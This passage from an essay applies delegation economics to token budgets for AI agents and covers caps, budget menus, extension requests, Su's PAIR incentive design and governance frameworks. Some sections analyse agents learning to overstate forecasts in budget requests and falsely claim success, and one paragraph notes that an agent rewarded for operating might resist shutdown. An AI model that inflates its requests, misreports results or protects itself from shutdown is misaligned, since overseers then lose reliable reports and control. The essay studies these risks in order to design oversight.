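| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, a cap gains the principal little more than trusting the agent would. At a bias of 0.5, the agent wants at least 0.5 for every task, so the cap acts as a fixed amount. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, credit Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano with proving in 1991 that no other set of permitted amounts does better than a cap in this case. A cap is often also best under weaker assumptions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that the principal should permit a single continuous range if the two parties' preferences are similar enough, and Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The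 Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps*, give more general conditions.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Applying this model to language-model agents is only an illustration. None of the agent experiments described above measured $b$, and several of the model's assumptions are doubtful.

The model assumes that the agent knows exactly how many tokens the task warrants. If an agent has no bias but its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.29, or 580,000 tokens, acting on them gives an expected loss of about 0.084, slightly worse than under a fixed budget. Agents whose time forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 or more could easily make errors this large about tokens.

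The principal also has to know the bias. A cap of 0.7 suits an agent with a bias of 0.3, but for an agent with a bias of 0.1 it raises the expected loss from 0.010 under full freedom to 0.015. A cap of 0.9 is too loose for an agent with a bias of 0.3, but it still reduces the loss from 0.090 to 0.063. In this model, a cap that is too loose always reduces the loss somewhat, while one that is too tight can increase it.

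Some agents have a negative bias, meaning they stop too early. The remedy is a minimum, such as requiring further attempts before the agent can finish. Laussel and Long (2019) studied how voters should limit a politician whose preferences they don't know, and found that it is best to set both a minimum and a maximum. They also found that the permitted range should be wider when the right decision is harder to predict. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a principal facing several agents of unknown bias should give them all the same cap if errors become much worse as they get larger.

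The distribution of tasks matters even more. Suppose tasks deserve 1 million tokens on average, and those that deserve more than any given amount exceed it by an average of 1 million. This is a long-tailed distribution, in which a few tasks deserve many times the average. If the agent would use 600,000 more tokens than each task deserves, then wherever the operator sets the cap, the tasks that reach it deserve an average of 400,000 tokens more than the cap. In the model, it is then best to have no cap. An operator may still need one to plan spending, but can't claim that it gives each task a better amount of compute.

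Squared error also treats using too much and using too little as equally bad. A search that needs 1 million tokens to produce anything useful may be worthless if it stops at 900,000, whereas using 1.1 million wastes only 100,000. This is a reason to set the cap above the level the model gives, unless the agent saves good intermediate results.

An agent has to use some compute to find out how hard a task is. Ball and Gao studied agents who can learn the right amount if they put in effort. When the bias is small, the best rule sets a cap and also forbids amounts close to what an uninformed agent would choose. With a bias of 0.1, an uninformed agent would choose 0.6, or 1.2 million tokens. An operator might therefore forbid runs of between 1 million and 1.4 million tokens, so that an agent that doesn't investigate has to settle for an amount it likes less. This could motivate an agent that is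 put off by the effort of investigating, but it might not affect one that skips the investigation only because it has learned to give brief answers.

### A menu of budgets

Offering an agent a few fixed budget sizes sometimes works better than setting a cap. Suppose the right budget for each task is 1, 2 or 3 million tokens, and the agent's preferred budget is always 400,000 tokens higher. Under a cap, the agent would take the extra 400,000 whenever it could. If the operator offers only 1, 2 or 3 million, the agent will choose the right budget each time. For a 1-million-token task, it will choose 1 million because that is closer to its preferred 1.4 million than 2 million is.

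Anesi and Seidmann prove that a menu like this gives the principal the ideal result if the possible needs are equally spaced and equally likely, and the agent's bias is at most half the gap between them. With a larger bias, the agent would choose the next size up, and the principal would have to adjust the menu. Real tasks rarely come in three exact sizes, but an operator whose tasks fall into clear groups could still use this approach, as long as the agent must use the whole amount it chooses or return the rest at the end.

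### Requests for more budget

A cap can be raised, and companies have long had procedures for doing so. Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process, Incentives, and Information*, explain these procedures as a response to managers who know more than headquarters and have different incentives. As Malenko (2018) describes their model in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, headquarters gives a manager an initial allocation, which the manager can increase at the risk of an audit.

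Malenko extends the model to a series of projects and a manager who likes to spend. Headquarters gives the manager a spending account and tops it up over time. The manager pays for small projects from this account without asking, but sends any project that needs more than a set threshold to headquarters for an audit. Headquarters then pays for the whole project if the need is real, and penalises the manager if it isn't.

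Under this rule, headquarters should audit large projects even when the account could cover them. An agent with 1.5 million tokens left would have to ask before starting a single experiment that uses 500,000. The operator would fund an approved experiment separately from the agent's ordinary budget, because the audit has already removed the reason to exaggerate. But Malenko's basic model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth and that the manager cares about its future budget. An agent that runs for only one task may not care about its future budget.

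Checking requests also costs money. *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998) concludes that headquarters should delegate more when investigations are more expensive. Suppose a review takes $15 of an engineer's time and catches every unjustified request, and three in ten requests are unjustified. The review is worthwhile only for requests above $50, since 0.3 × $50 is $15. A program could approve smaller requests automatically, but it would need to limit their total, because an agent could otherwise split a large request into small ones.

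For a larger request, the person deciding needs to know:

- how much the agent wants, and when it will stop if it still hasn't succeeded
- how the best result has changed as spending has increased
- what the agent would do differently from the attempts that failed
- how likely the extra work is to succeed, and how much the result would be worth
- what the principal will receive if the answer is no

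The harness should fill in the spending and the scores from its own log, so that the agent only has to explain and forecast.

The forecast is the hardest part to judge. In the earlier example, a problem has a 50% chance of being unsolvable, and each attempt at a solvable problem succeeds 10% of the time. Suppose that after 20 failures the agent asks for 20 more attempts and writes, correctly, that 20 attempts solve a solvable problem 88% of the time. The failures have lowered the chance that the problem is solvable to 11%, so the extension has only a 9.5% chance of success. If success is worth 1 and each attempt uses compute worth 0.01, the extension would use compute worth about 0.19 on average, for an expected benefit of 0.095. The principal should refuse the extension, but someone who mistook the 88% for its chance of success would approve it.

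Whoever pays for extra compute should decide whether to grant it, or explicitly delegate that decision. Another copy of the same model is a poor judge because it may repeat the agent's mistakes. The operator should also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers a request for more. The safest default is to end the run and return the best result so far.

### How an agent could learn to overstate its needs

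An agent could learn to exaggerate without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose reviewers in training approve 40% of cautious requests for budget extensions and 80% of confident ones, and an extension rescues half of the failing runs. Cautious requests then lead to success 20% of the time and confident ones 40% of the time. Training that rewards only success will make confident requests more common, whether or not the confidence is justified.

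The operator can detect overstated forecasts by comparing them with results. If an agent repeatedly claims a 50% chance of success but succeeds in only 20% of the runs that receive an extension, reviewers should discount its claims. However, reviewers see what an extension achieves only when they grant it. To find out whether they are refusing good requests, they could occasionally grant a small, randomly chosen request that they would normally refuse.

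Training can also penalize the agent for using extra compute, so that a confident request improves its reward only if the extension is likely to be worthwhile. If the penalty is too high, the agent may learn never to ask and to give up on tasks that deserved more work. Companies can make similar errors. Harris and Raviv's 1996 model predicts that they invest too little when capital is very productive and too much when it isn't.

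### Budgets as rewards

An operator could also make an agent's budget depend on its past results. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes a contract that does this for personal agents that work for the same person over weeks or months. Before each task, the system, called PAIR (Personal Agent Incentive Runtime), chooses the agent's model, thinking time, memory and permissions, and how thoroughly to check its work. It enforces the budget as a hard limit. Permissions rise through five levels, from reading files to spending money, and the person the agent works for has to approve each action at the highest level.

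Su argues that an incentive must meet three conditions: the principal can set it and the agent can observe it, it depends on verified results, and it changes what the agent can do or what it receives. A sentence in the prompt that promises a bonus meets none of them.

Verification matters because an agent rewarded for claiming success has a reason to claim it every time. Suppose there are $K$ independent checks, and check $k$ catches a share $s_k$ of false claims. If getting caught makes a false claim unprofitable, Su's limit on the share of claimed successes that are false is

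$$\gamma \le \prod_{k=1}^{K} (1-s_k).$$

A check that catches 60% of false claims lets 40% through, and adding a second such check reduces that to 16% if the two make errors independently. An operator could apply the same reasoning to claims in an agent's budget requests. But if both checks use the same model, they may miss the same false claims, so the second would add little.

Su tested the complete design only in simulation. The simulated agent responds to incentives because Su programmed it to, so the results show that the design is coherent but don't show whether real agents would respond. The value produced per unit of resources rose from 7.1 with a fixed setup to 16.7 with PAIR, but fell to 3.6 when Su removed the part that matches resources to tasks. Removing the reward for a long working relationship changed the result by only 0.1%, so with these settings the simulation offers little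 support for making agents earn their budgets over time.

Su also tested two real models on 60 short tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, running each task under four conditions for a total of 240 runs. Adding a message that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success changed the success rate from 90.0% to 86.7%, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.62). A simplified version of PAIR sent valuable tasks to a larger model with a larger thinking budget, checked every answer and allowed one retry. Without the message about bonuses, this version raised success from 90% to 100% (p = 0.032). All the improvement came from the 15 calendar tasks, because the models already solved all the others.

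The simplified version cost 4.8 times as much per task, so it produced less value per unit of cost. Su concludes that the extra resources provided reliability that these tasks didn't need. But that ratio is a poor guide when failures are expensive. By Su's figures, the extra cost per task was equivalent to about 3,100 tokens from the smaller model, and it prevented one failure in every ten tasks. It was therefore worthwhile if avoiding a failure was worth more than about 31,000 of those tokens, as it easily would be for many appointments.

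The experiment changed the model, the thinking budget, the checking and the retries at the same time, so it doesn't show how much the larger budget contributed. The agents also never earned a budget through good work or asked for a larger one.

An agent that learns to treat a larger budget as a reward also has a motive to seek one. Su acknowledges a similar risk with shutdown, since an agent that benefits from continuing to operate has something to lose from being shut down, and a capable one might learn to protect itself. An operator can avoid much of this risk by raising reliable agents' caps as an administrative decision, without making larger budgets part of what training rewards.

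### Autonomy levels and official frameworks

Official documents offer little guidance on how large an agent's budget should be. Neither Article 14 of the EU AI Act nor the autonomy levels in Singapore's framework for AI agents set a limit on an agent's compute or search.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement, adapted from a scale by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

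| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, or steps in after failures |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing during the run, but may audit it afterwards |

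An operator has to choose an agent's compute budget separately from its level of autonomy, because one does not determine the other. An agent that needs approval for every action could use a billion tokens to prepare one proposal, while an agent that never needs approval could be capped at 20,000 tokens.

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the country's digital development ministry (MDDI), describes the framework as guidance for organisations. IMDA's summary of the framework recommends limiting agents' access to tools and outside systems, and requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. The summary doesn't mention a compute limit, but it does say that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale, which is a reason for limits that work without a person watching.

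Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns human oversight of systems that the EU classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* explains that the oversight should be proportional to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the people responsible must be able to stop the system or override its decisions. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and medicine, so the rule usually wouldn't cover an agent that speeds up a program.

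A compute cap could be part of the oversight for an agent that screens job applicants, since it stops a run even when nobody is watching. But it wouldn't help a reviewer notice that the agent had rejected a good candidate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) suggests that compliance tests may range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An operator could easily use a checklist to confirm that a cap exists, but only an experiment could show whether reviewers catch bad decisions.

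### Developer, operator and user

The developer, the operator and the user have to divide the job of setting limits because they know different things and have different interests.

| Party | What it knows best | How its interests may distort the limit | What it is best placed to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves with different budgets | Earns more from heavy use if it charges per token, and less if it charges a flat fee | Defaults, budget controls and training to respect limits |
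| Operator | Costs and results across many runs | May cut useful work to save money | The hard cap, the total for all runs and the rules for extensions |
| User | What the result is worth and when it is needed | May want too much if someone else pays | A lower cap, a deadline and extensions within the operator's cap |

If each party sets its own limit, the lowest one applies:

$$B = \min(B_{\text{developer}},\ B_{\text{operator}},\ B_{\text{user}}).$$

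Suppose the developer's service allows 5 million tokens, the operator allows 2 million and the user chooses 1 million. The run stops at 1 million. The user can raise that limit to 2 million without asking anyone, but needs the operator's agreement to go further. The agent can stop earlier if it has permission to, but it can't raise any of the three limits. Su treats permissions similarly, letting a personal agent do only what both its principal and the outside service allow.

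The delegation problem recurs when a user can approve extensions but doesn't pay for them. The user knows more about the task than the operator does, and may want more compute than the task warrants. The operator could charge the user's department for the compute or set a separate cap for each user. Charging makes more sense when needs vary widely and users can judge them, because a low cap would cut off the tasks that warrant the most compute.

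Responsibility can also be unclear when several organisations are involved. IMDA advises companies to define who is responsible for what, both internally and with outside vendors. For compute, the operator should name the person who can approve going over the cap and who answers for the bill. The developer should be responsible for making its controls work as documented and for announcing changes to its defaults, such as the lower default effort in Claude Opus 5.5.
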